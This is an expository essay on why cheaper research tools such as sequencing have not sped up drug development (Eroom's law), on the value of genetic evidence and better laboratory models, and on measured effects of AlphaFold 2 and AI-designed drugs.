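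A new use of a cheap step adds most when it produces something people want without much further work, as in prenatal testing for Down's syndrome. If the results only raise new questions, the benefits come only after other steps. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's predicted structures led to more basic research on neglected proteins, but not yet to more early drug development.

Removing a later step can save far more time than making an earlier one free. If a step that took 5% of a project's time becomes instant and also makes half of the remaining work unnecessary, the whole project becomes 2.1 times as fast, instead of 1.05 times. People have to trust the step's result enough to skip that work. Boeing could drop most of its wind tunnel tests because engineers knew from experience how well the simulations matched the tunnel results.

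Machines can also take over several neighbouring steps together. When AI does the second and fourth steps of a job, a person has to check its work twice and do the third step in between. If AI can also do the third step, one check may be enough. Demirer, Horton and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to come in such chains, and that people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. A small improvement in AI can therefore have a large effect if it lets AI do the missing step in a chain.

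Jones and Tonetti's own history of automation supports part of this objection. They estimate that US private-sector productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950. On that evidence, an AI tool that spreads to new steps of research should speed up research much more than one that only gets cheaper at the step it already does.

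By 2022, US regulators no longer needed to wait for thousands of volunteers to catch Covid before authorising an updated booster. On 30 June that year they advised manufacturers to match their boosters to the newest variants, and they authorised the new versions 62 days later, on 31 August. They relied on antibody results from a slightly different booster, animal data, and the record of the original vaccines. They could do so because the large trials of 2020 and later studies had linked antibodies to protection, though some of their advisers thought the evidence for the new boosters was too thin.

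## Why did new medicines not arrive faster as sequencing became cheap?

In 2012 the investment analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year by the drug industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. Between 1950 and 2010 this ratio fell about 80-fold, halving roughly every nine years. They called the trend Eroom's law, reversing the name "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the regular doubling of transistors on a chip.

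Sequencing is the most extreme case of a tool that got much better while drugs got more expensive to develop, but other tools of early drug research also improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes a list of these improvements from the 2012 paper. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays took at least a thousand times fewer hours than 50 years earlier, and testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s.

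### What Eroom's law measures

Regulators kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, but companies spent more and more on each one, so the number of approvals per dollar fell.

In the OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell lists several weaknesses of such measures. The ratio counts every drug equally, although the Covid vaccines let billions of people return to normal life and most new drugs are only slightly better than older ones. The data sources also changed over time, as did the standard for approval. Until 1962, US companies didn't have to prove that a drug worked, and a later review found that nearly a third of the older products it examined were ineffective. Removing a third of the early drugs from the count would reduce the fall from 80-fold to about 50-fold.

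The ratio also compares each year's approvals with the same year's spending, although companies spent most of the money on those drugs years earlier. This matters less because, if spending grows at a steady rate, the mismatch lowers the ratio by the same proportion every year and leaves the trend unchanged.

### The years since 2010

The number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010, as Michael Ringel and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group showed in "Breaking Eroom's Law" (2020), which Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) discuss in *Journal Club*. Approvals have roughly doubled since around 2010, and spending has grown at a similar pace. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat", though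 *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor in The Century of Biology, says that Eroom's law has steadily continued.

However, according to the OECD essay, the number of eligible patients per new drug fell as approvals rose, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans.

Some of the improvement may also come from easier rules. ICER's *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2026) reports that about 200 drugs are now on the market under accelerated approval, which requires less evidence at first, and that companies have used it much more since the late 2010s. That increase came too late to explain why the fall stopped as early as 2010, but it may have helped keep the ratio from falling again.

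Other measures still look poor. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that the average cost for a group of large companies to bring a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. It attributes most of the rise to causes other than inflation, but US consumer prices rose by nearly half in those years, so the real increase was about 50%. The expected return on the companies' late-stage drugs fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

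Drugs also take longer to develop. The average time from first human trial to approval was 9.3 years in the 2025 benchmark from Norstella's *Introducing the Pipeline-to-Patient Productivity Index (P3i)*, up from 8.4 in 2020. The number of drugs in development quadrupled from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*, while yearly approvals about doubled. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies, reports that efficiency has recently stabilised but estimates the cost of a novel drug at more than $3.5 billion.

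### Four possible causes

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed four main causes, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new song would be hard to sell if it had to be better than the Beatles and people could get all the Beatles' songs for free. New drugs similarly compete with old ones whose patents have expired, and generic versions of those often cost about a tenth as much as the branded versions. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today.

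The need to beat cheap, effective older drugs explains well why companies largely stopped looking for new antibiotics and blood pressure drugs. It explains less well the lack of progress on advanced Alzheimer's disease, which has no such drug and where nearly all candidates have still failed. Older drugs may contribute indirectly, though. As companies leave the diseases they can already treat, they move to diseases that resisted earlier research, so the average project gets harder even if no individual disease becomes harder to treat.

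Stricter regulation is another possible cause. After thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, and regulators have since added requirements more often than they have dropped them. If regulation were the main cause, the fall should have been much steeper after 1962, but it was fairly steady from 1950. Regulators also make companies run expensive tests to find out whether a drug works, but these rules don't cause drugs to be ineffective.

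Still, trials have become far more expensive. The Century of Biology reports that George Yancopoulos, who co-founded the drug company Regeneron in 1988, said a trial cost about $10,000 per patient then and can cost $500,000 now. That is up to 18 times as much after inflation. Regulators are responsible for only part of the increase. Deloitte also blames more complicated trials, rare diseases whose patients are hard to find, and competition between cancer trials for the same patients.

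Scannell's third cause was a habit of overspending on research. Drug research was so profitable for so long that companies had little reason to economise. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, while today its research spending exceeds its profits. Returns began to fall around 2000. If waste were the main problem, companies should have responded by cutting it, and the cost per drug should have fallen, but it levelled off at best. Scannell now thinks this cause has become less important.

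The last proposed cause was too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening. From the 1980s, companies increasingly chose a single protein as the target, tested huge numbers of compounds to find those that bound to it most strongly, and left more realistic tests for later. Earlier drug hunters worked with fewer compounds but learned more about each. In the 1960s, James Black's team tested possible heart drugs on beating guinea pig hearts. The same approach led to drugs against stomach ulcers in the early 1970s. Some tests in live animals measured acid production, side effects and how long the drug stayed in the body together.

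Scannell told Lubroth that early target-based projects often produced compounds that bound strongly to their targets but had other flaws that nobody could fix later. The share of drugs that succeeded in trials stayed flat or fell, when it should have risen if mass screening had worked as its supporters hoped. This shows that testing more compounds wasn't enough. It doesn't prove that screening made research worse, because companies were moving to harder diseases at the same time.

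### Where the money goes and where drugs fail

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of drug development that starts after a company has chosen its target. Phase I trials mainly test safety, and phase III trials check in many more patients whether a benefit seen in phase II is real.

| Step | Share that succeed | Years | Projects needed per approved drug | Spending per approved drug, in $ millions |
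|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 80% | 1 | 24.3 | 24 |
| Picking the most promising | 75% | 1.5 | 19.4 | 49 |
| Improving them | 85% | 2 | 14.6 | 146 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 69% | 1 | 12.4 | 62 |
| Phase I | 54% | 1.5 | 8.6 | 128 |
| Phase II | 34% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 185 |
| Phase III | 70% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 235 |
| Regulatory review | 91% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 44 |

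The total is $873 million and 13.5 years. The cost roughly doubles to $1.8 billion if we include the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

Making the search for molecules free would save $24 million, or 3%. If half of all drugs passed phase II instead of a third, companies would need to start about a third fewer projects for each approval. They would spend less on every step up to and including phase II, saving about $190 million, or 22%.

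Other estimates put even less of the cost at the start. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US health department that attributes 7% of spending to work before human trials. Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues, who did that work, estimate that taking one successful drug through every step costs $173 million. Including failures raises this to $516 million, so failures make up about two thirds of what companies actually spend. Adding the cost of waiting brings the total to $879 million. A 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, puts the share due to failures at three quarters. Published estimates of the full cost range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, mostly because researchers disagree about what to include.

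Sequencing mainly helps researchers choose a target, a step that isn't in Paul's table. Sequencing could cut costs substantially only by helping companies choose targets less likely to fail years later in phase II. Finding more targets would not be enough, because companies already had plenty.

### Why a better test beats a bigger search

Around 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, although nearly all of them looked promising in cells or animals. The predictive validity of such a laboratory model is how well its results predict results in patients. Scannell and Bosley measure it as a correlation, ρ. Drug candidates would rank in exactly the same order in the model as in patients if ρ were 1, while choosing the model's best candidates would be no better than choosing at random if ρ were 0.

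In their simplest calculation, every candidate has a laboratory score *Y* and a patient score *R*. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A company takes a candidate forward if *Y* is above a threshold *y*, and the drug works if *R* is above a threshold *r*. The chance that a candidate the company takes forward will work is

chance of success = P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*)

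Suppose that one candidate in 100 would work in patients, which sets *r* at 2.33. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Correlation ρ | Company keeps the best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 12% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

If a company uses a poor model (ρ = 0.2) and keeps the best 1 in 1,000 candidates, each one it keeps has a 5% chance of success. Screening a hundred times as many candidates for each one kept raises that chance to 7%. Improving the model slightly instead, to ρ = 0.3, raises it from 5% to 8% with no extra screening.

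This happens because a candidate's expected patient score is its laboratory score multiplied by ρ. The best 1 in 1,000 candidates have an average laboratory score of 3.4, so with ρ at 0.2 their average patient score is only 0.7. Screening a hundred times as many candidates raises the average laboratory score to 4.5, but the average patient score only to 0.9. Improving ρ to 0.3 without the extra screening raises the average patient score to 1.0. In the table, screening also becomes much more useful once the model is good. With ρ at 0.5, screening a hundred times as many candidates doubles the chance of success.

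Adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones. Scannell and Bosley compared a single test that has a 0.9 correlation with results in patients to a series of three tests that each have a 0.6 correlation. It took 14 candidates to get one success with the single test and 70 with the three tests. A second test can even make decisions worse if its results mostly match the first test's butZpredict little about patients. For example, two mouse models with the same unrealistic feature may give very similar results.

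Scannell and Bosley think the average quality of laboratory models fell over time because good models were used less once they had led to effective drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked well in people. When those drugs became cheap, companies stopped looking for new ones, and researchers were left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, whose models are poor. Researchers keep using the poor models because those diseases remain uncured and they have no better models.

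The mathematics is sound, but this history is a hypothesis. Nobody can measure ρ directly, because that would mean giving patients many untested drugs, including ones that failed in the laboratory. Scannell and Bosley accept that any estimate will be an educated guess. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* provides indirect support, citing estimates that other laboratories can't reproduce 75 to 90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals. Such results are unlikely to predict much about patients.

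Poor models also can't explain all of Eroom's law. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed today. Even if every one had succeeded in 1950, the lower success rate would account for only a tenfold fall. Higher spending per candidate must account for the remaining factor of eight or more, or for nearly all of the 80-fold fall if success rates have stayed flat. Poor models may have added to that spending, for instance by leading companies to test more compounds or run bigger trials to detect smaller benefits. But they are a better explanation for why better tools didn't raise success rates than for why costs rose so much.

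A company that pays for a better disease model often can't keep the benefit to itself. Once it publishes early trial results, competitors learn which target works and can make their own drugs against it. Academics have little reason to do the work either, since checking whether a mouse responds to known drugs as patients do is slow and rarely leads to a famous paper. Scannell told Lubroth that people in the industry often know their models are bad but avoid saying so, because managers might cut their projects.

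### Drugs with genetic support

Human genetics can partly avoid this problem because its evidence comes from people. If people born with a less active version of a protein rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well prevent it, because the inherited difference acts somewhat like the drug would.

Matthew Nelson and colleagues tested this idea in 2015 by looking for genetic evidence linking drugs' targets to the diseases the drugs were meant to treat. According to *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, they found such evidence for 2% of target-disease pairs in preclinical research and 8.2% of those with an approved drug. They estimated that genetic support roughly doubled the chance of success. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that it more than doubled the chance when the responsible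 gene was clear.

The largest analysis, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024), compared 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease from a database of drug programmes with 81,939 links between genes and traits. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market, and 3.7 times as likely for diseases caused by a single gene. The advantage was greatest in phases II and III, where companies find out whether a drug works. Variants with tiny effects were about as useful as variants with larger ones. A drug can change a protein's activity much more than a common variant does, so a small genetic effect doesn't imply a small drug effect.

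Most of this evidence is retrospective. Geneticists usually found the link after the drug programme had started, and a successful drug may have encouraged them to study its target. This bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Nelson's team found a 1.8-fold advantage using only genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome without favouring known targets. King and colleagues found that for single-gene diseases, genetic evidence also predicted later successes. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials which stopped early were less likely than others to have genetic support.

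The best-known success is PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 a French team traced very high cholesterol in some families to mutations that made the protein overactive. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues in Dallas then looked for people with mutations that had the opposite effect. In their 2006 study, about 2.6% of black participants had a mutation that disabled one copy of the gene. Their LDL cholesterol was 28% lower than other black participants', and they had 88% less coronary heart disease over 15 years. US regulators approved two drugs that block PCSK9 in 2015. In a trial of 27,564 patients, one of the drugs lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% and reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 15% over about two years. People with the mutation probably benefited much more because their cholesterol had been low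 all their lives.

*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier. Researchers already knew that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart disease, so they could see within weeks whether a drug was working. They rarely have such a good early sign. The discovery also came years before the price of sequencing collapsed in 2008. The French team followed the disease through families, and the Dallas team sequenced a single gene.

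Knowing the cause of a single-gene disease can make drug development much more reliable. *ENPP1 in Blood and Bone* cites an 88% chance of approval for drugs that replace a missing or faulty protein in such diseases, compared with 15% for other drugs. Scannell and Bosley credit genetics with much of the rise in approvals since about 2012, because it helped researchers match laboratory models to patients with particular cancers and rare diseases. Sequencing has therefore probably helped to halt Eroom's law, though mostly through drugs for small groups of patients.

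### Why so few programmes had genetic support

Companies do not seem to insist on genetic support, even though it may more than double the chance of success. When Minikel and colleagues took their data in December 2022, only 4.8% of active programmes in human trials had it, barely more than the 4.2% of programmes that companies had abandoned.

This limits how much genetics could have done so far. Suppose 10% of programmes succeed without genetic support and 26% succeed with it. If 4.8% of programmes have support, 1,000 programmes would produce about 108 drugs, compared with 100 if none had it. If half had support, they would produce 180. That would be a large gain for the industry, but less than a doubling.

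Much of the genetic evidence is too new to have led to medicines. Most of the genetic links in the data come from the previous five years. Where genetic evidence did prompt a drug programme, it took an average of 13 years from the discovery to the first trial and 21 years to approval. PCSK9, an unusually successful case, was also unusually fast, taking 12 years in all.

Many genes also make difficult targets. Blocking an overactive protein with a drug is easier than replacing a missing one, and many proteins have no good place for a drug to bind. But this can't be the whole explanation, because companies have made little use of genetic evidence even for targets they could already reach with a drug. Minikel and colleagues looked at 1,147 genetically supported targets for which a drug had already reached human trials. Companies had tried only a third of these targets against any disease that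 the genetic evidence linked to them. Of all genetically supported pairs of gene and disease, only 1.1% had reached human trials.

Companies may have good reasons for ignoring most of the other 99%. By 2024, genome-wide association studies had linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding genes with stronger evidence from single-gene forms of the disease, only three of the 862 were targets of approved diabetes drugs. Four of the 19 genes linked to single-gene forms were targets. The 2.6-fold advantage applies to drugs that companies had already chosen to test in people, often for other reasons. It doesn't show how well a company would do by picking genes from a list of associations, and the diabetes results suggest that it would often choose badly.

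### Did geneticists promise too much?

The physiologist Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth are among the critics who think these results show that the genomic approach was oversold. The OECD essay cites their 2019 argument for the point that genetic methods have helped much less with common diseases than with rare ones. Common diseases also depend on age, diet, smoking and other causes, so finding one more gene with a small effect may not reveal a good way to treat them. Scannell uses the term "genetic triumphalism" for the belief that genetics and molecular biology have been shown to be the right way to do biology. He points out that some important psychiatric drugs act on many proteins at once, and that doctors still don't fully understand how metformin, a standard diabetes drug, works. A search for a single target would probably have missed these drugs.

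Defenders of genomics reply that it is too early to judge. With an average delay of 21 years, most drugs based on the genome-wide studies that began in earnest around 2007 wouldn't arrive until about 2028 or later. *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* argues that the decline in research productivity may be reversing, and that genetics is increasingly driving the improvement, first in rare diseases and cancer and more recently in common diseases. Minikel and colleagues likewise think geneticists still have many useful discoveries to make.

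Francis Collins expected gene-based drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure by 2020, so the critics are right about the promises. The defenders are also right that a project that takes 21 years can't be judged after 15. But almost any disappointing record can be explained away by a long delay, so the defenders' case is much stronger if it includes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

One such prediction is that if the average delay from genetic discovery to first trial is 13 years, the share of new programmes with genetic support should have begun to rise around 2020 and should be clearly higher by the early 2030s. The small difference that Minikel and colleagues found in 2022 doesn't yet support the defenders, but a clear rise wasn't expected that soon. Delays could also be shorter than in the past, because many older programmes began before researchers had good tools for acting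 on genetic discoveries.

A stronger test would compare programmes that companies started because of genetic evidence with similar programmes for the same diseases. Researchers would have to list both groups before knowing the results. If the genetically supported drugs for common diseases still succeeded two or three times as often in phases II and III, the defenders would be largely right. The critics would be largely right if the advantage shrank as companies moved beyond the most obvious targets, or appeared only in rare diseases. The number of patients who benefit would be more informative than the number of approvals, since companies can raise approvals by developing drugs for ever smaller groups.

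Even clear evidence that genetics helps drug development wouldn't show that cheap sequencing was responsible. Most genome-wide association studies used genotyping chips instead, and Minikel and colleagues left out nearly all studies based on sequencing. They suggest that sequencing studies may be better at identifying the exact variant responsible. If so, drug programmes based on sequencing should succeed more often than those based on chips. Researchers could check this once enough of both have finished their trials.

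## Have AI tools sped up the fields that adopted them?

Cheap sequencing also let biologists infer the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, because a gene's DNA specifies the order of amino acids in its protein. Experimenters have worked out the shapes of fewer than one in a thousand of these proteins. In late 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, an AI program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists have had free access to it since July 2021, so it offers one of the longest records of what happens when a narrow AI tool makes one of a field's hardest tasks nearly free.

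### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on protein sequences and on the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, which researchers had been filling for fifty years. The program relies heavily on comparing a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often accompanies a compensating change in the other. Positions that change together as proteins evolve are therefore probably close together in the folded shape.

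Every two years since 1994, computational biologists have tested programs that predict protein structures, using structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids the program puts in about the right place. The judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that the winning team's average rarely passed 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold scored nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 two years later.

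In July 2021 DeepMind released the program and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the collection had grown to more than 200 million. Each prediction comes with a confidence score, which has proved a good guide to its accuracy.

AlphaFold usually predicts a single shape for a protein, although many proteins switch between several as they work. Researchers still struggle to predict these changes and how other molecules will bind, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026). The article reports that DeepMind has since dissolved the team, which had largely solved the problem it set out to solve.

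### Experimenters carried on

Hill and Stein found that researchers deposited experimental protein structures at the same or a very slightly higher rate after AlphaFold2's release in July 2021. The rate should have fallen if predictions could replace experiments. Their count covered 2017 to early 2024 and excluded Covid proteins and batches of near-duplicates. Researchers weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the structures near the end of the period came from data collected after the release. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

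The archive's yearly totals show no surge either. Annual releases grew by 52% between 2015 and 2020, and by 17% between 2020 and 2025.

Researchers had good reasons to keep determining structures by experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, which found that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold 2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. An experimenter can also study a protein while it is bound to a particular drug, which is often what a chemist wants to see. But Hill and Stein also raise the possibility that scientists with rare skills and secure jobs keep using those skills after the results are no longer worth the cost.

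AlphaFold 2 changed how crystallographers worked. Its predictions can serve as starting structures for molecular replacement, which uses a similar protein's structure to estimate the phases missing from X-ray data. Before the release, crystallographers used this method for just under half of the X-ray structures that had no known relative in the archive. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, more than half of the molecular replacements for proteins without a close relative started from an AlphaFold prediction.

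Finding the phases therefore became easier for the most unfamiliar proteins, but the total hardly changed. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this, because making and crystallising the protein remained as hard as before. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reports that fewer than 3% of the proteins chosen in the American Protein Structure Initiative led to a deposited structure.

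### New proteins or familiar ones?

Researchers might have used AlphaFold 2 to study less familiar proteins even if the number of structures stayed the same. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) grouped the proteins in the archive by similarity and called a structure novel if it was the first solved in its group. Before AlphaFold 2, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the level projected from the old trend.

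This estimate assumes the share would have kept falling in a straight line, but a share that falls every year has to level off before it reaches zero. Sun and colleagues reply that the change came mainly in proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence, and in papers that cite AlphaFold 2. The citation evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers working on an unfamiliar protein have no experimental structure to start from and so have more reason to use a prediction and cite it. The confidence-score evidence is better, since a natural levelling-off should have affected all proteins.

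Mohnen and Gans reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. They compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. For proteins predicted with high confidence throughout, deposits rose by 41%, and further structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. The number of first structures didn't rise, and a larger share of them were of proteins close to ones already solved. Researchers deposited more structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, and fewer from new protein families.

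The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the total number of structures stayed roughly constant and the novel share stopped falling, the number of novel structures stayed roughly constant too, which fits Mohnen and Gans's finding that the number of first structures didn't rise. The two teams disagree mostly about what would have happened without AlphaFold 2. Sun and colleagues think the number of novel structures would have fallen, while Mohnen and Gans think researchers would have explored more widely.

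Other evidence leaves it unclear whether researchers moved towards or away from proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well. Hill and Stein found that the average confidence score of the proteins researchers solved fell by about one point out of 100. That change is too small to mean much, but the score should have risen if researchers had turned strongly towards well-predicted proteins. Hill and Stein also cite Qian (2026), which found that within narrow classes of proteins, researchers moved away from those that AlphaFold 2 predicts very well, especially when few other scientists needed the structure. We would expect this if predictions replaced some of the less useful experiments.

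Mohnen and Gans worry about training data for the next generation of AI. A structure from an unexplored protein family is especially useful for training later programs, but the laboratory that solves it gets no reward for that. Governments once paid for such structures through the structural genomics programmes.

### Why users can gain while the total stays flat

AlphaFold 2 looks much more powerful when we compare its users with other researchers. *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (2025), by David Ampudia Vicente and George Richardson of the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, followed structural biologists from 2018 to early 2025. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the two say they kept control of its methods and conclusions. The study counted researchers as users once they cited AlphaFold 2 or work that builds on it, and compared them with similar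 researchers who had cited neither.

| Outcome | Individual researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Structures deposited | 45.3% more | 26.8% more |
| First structures of a protein | 48.8% more | 44.3% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more | 5.1% more |
| Citations from other papers | 8.1% more | 10.4% more |
| Citations from patents | 22.6% more | 34.2% more |
| Citations from clinical articles | No clear difference | No clear difference |

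Google DeepMind (2025) describes the study as independent and says it found an increase of over 40% in novel structures among users. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't claim to have isolated a causal link.

Users can gain this much even if the field's total output stays flat. Suppose 100 researchers each solve one structure a year, and 20 of them start using AlphaFold 2. If each user then solves 45% more structures than each non-user, but the field still produces 100, each user solves 1.33 a year and each non-user 0.92, so the non-users' losses cancel out the users' gains.

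This could happen if users took a larger share of something scarce, such as grants, students or synchrotron time. It could also happen without AlphaFold 2 having any effect, if the people who adopted it were about to have a productive few years anyway. A researcher with good data from an unfamiliar protein has an obvious reason to try the program at that point, but would probably have published a first structure later without it.

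Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that people who adopted other new methods in structural biology at about the same time mostly showed no such gain. This is their best argument, and it makes it unlikely that AlphaFold 2 simply attracted scientists who try every new method. But AlphaFold 2 may still have attracted people who already had an unusual protein to solve.

The gain may also be real but too small to see in the total. If the other 80 researchers had kept solving one structure each, the field would have produced 109 structures instead of 100. A 9% increase over several years would be easy to miss in figures that also reflect the pandemic and the growing use of cryo-electron microscopy. So AlphaFold 2 may have raised the output of experimental structures a little, but nowhere near 40%.

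### Research on neglected proteins

Most biologists who need a protein's structure don't solve structures themselves, and for them a good prediction may be enough. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had found a protein on zebrafish eggs that is essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. An AlphaFold prediction for a little-known sperm protein called Tmem81 led her team to suspect that it works with two other proteins. They confirmed this by experiment and published the result in 2024.

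Hill and Stein used a natural experiment to look for such effects across 546,646 proteins. About 8% of the proteins in the database they drew on already had an experimental structure, so biologists learned little from a predicted one. For the rest, the prediction was often the first good structure anyone had seen. Hill and Stein counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures, and compared the trends in the two groups before and after July 2021.

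The trends had been similar before the release. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the solved ones, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers on several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. Papers on protein function increased first, and work on how proteins interact and contribute to disease followed from about 2023.

Hill and Stein's method gives relative figures, which don't measure how much the whole field grew. Each solved protein had attracted roughly ten times as many papers as each unsolved one. Suppose eight of 100 proteins have structures and ten papers each, and the other 92 have no structure and one paper each, for a total of 172 papers. If papers on unsolved proteins rise by 25% and the others don't change, the total rises by 13%. But the method would find the same relative increase if biologists wrote no more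 papers than before and only changed their subjects, with 10% more papers on unsolved proteins and 12% fewer on solved ones.

The protein papers also cited AlphaFold surprisingly rarely. By 2024, only about 2% cited any of its three main publications. If AlphaFold 2 had caused the whole 35% difference by adding new papers, it would have accounted for about a quarter of that year's papers on previously unsolved proteins. Scientists often use a database without citing it, and papers on unsolved proteins did cite AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. Still, the gap between 2% and a quarter is large enough that other causes may have contributed to the difference.

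Hill and Stein made a second comparison, based on DeepMind's lack of predictions for proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids. Research grew faster on slightly longer proteins, which did get predictions. The estimate for 2024 ranges from twice as much research to 200 times as much, so it supports the view that the predictions increased research but gives almost no information about how much.

Sun and colleagues found a similar shift with different data. They used a language model to pick out 248,191 papers that drew on structural knowledge. The share of these papers that discussed genes whose proteins had no experimental structure fell until 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend, a relative increase of about 22%. Research on human genes that biologists had long neglected also recovered. Together, the two studies are good evidence that AlphaFold 2 changed what biologists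 study, but weaker evidence that it sped up biology as a whole.

### Drug research has not followed yet

Hill and Stein also counted published tests of whether drug-like molecules bind to a protein, and found no shift towards the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. They could have missed a moderate increase, because only about 1% of the proteins had any such tests and drug companies leave many of theirs unpublished.

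Hill and Stein think the most likely explanation is that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project. Chemists also want to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, and biologists had written very little about most of these proteins. Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting, since by one estimate drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. If their explanation is right, the new basic research should eventually lead to more drug projects, and the number of binding tests should rise first.

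Richardson and Ampudia Vicente found that AlphaFold 2's modest effect on patents and clinical research was much like that of other recent methods. In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) gives a similar reason for this modest effect. He writes that five years may be too short for a larger effect to appear, and that the program covers only a small part of the work that leads to a product. He expects larger effects from tools that can do several neighbouring tasks and connect to laboratory automation. AI weather models spread faster because people can use a forecast without further research.

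### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug companies also use AI more directly, to choose targets and design molecules, which can make the early work much faster. In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced the first trial of a drug designed with AI, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said they had found the drug in less than 12 months, but they dropped it after phase I.

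A better-known example is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and got from target to molecule in about 18 months. In the breakdown by Steven Paul and his colleagues, finding and improving a molecule normally takes 4.5 of the 13.5 years of developing a drug. Cutting those 4.5 years to 1.5 and changing nothing else would reduce the total to 10.5 years, which is 1.3 times as fast.

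In 2025 Insilico published results from a phase II trial with 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. This is encouraging, but each dose group had only about 18 patients, and promising results from trials of that size are often not repeated in larger ones.

The most advanced drug of this kind, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has an easier target. It came from a collaboration that combined physical simulation with machine learning, and its owner, Takeda, reported success in phase III in December 2025. Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, as does another drug that regulators approved in 2022. Computers helped chemists find a better molecule, but earlier research had already shown that blocking TYK2 helps patients.

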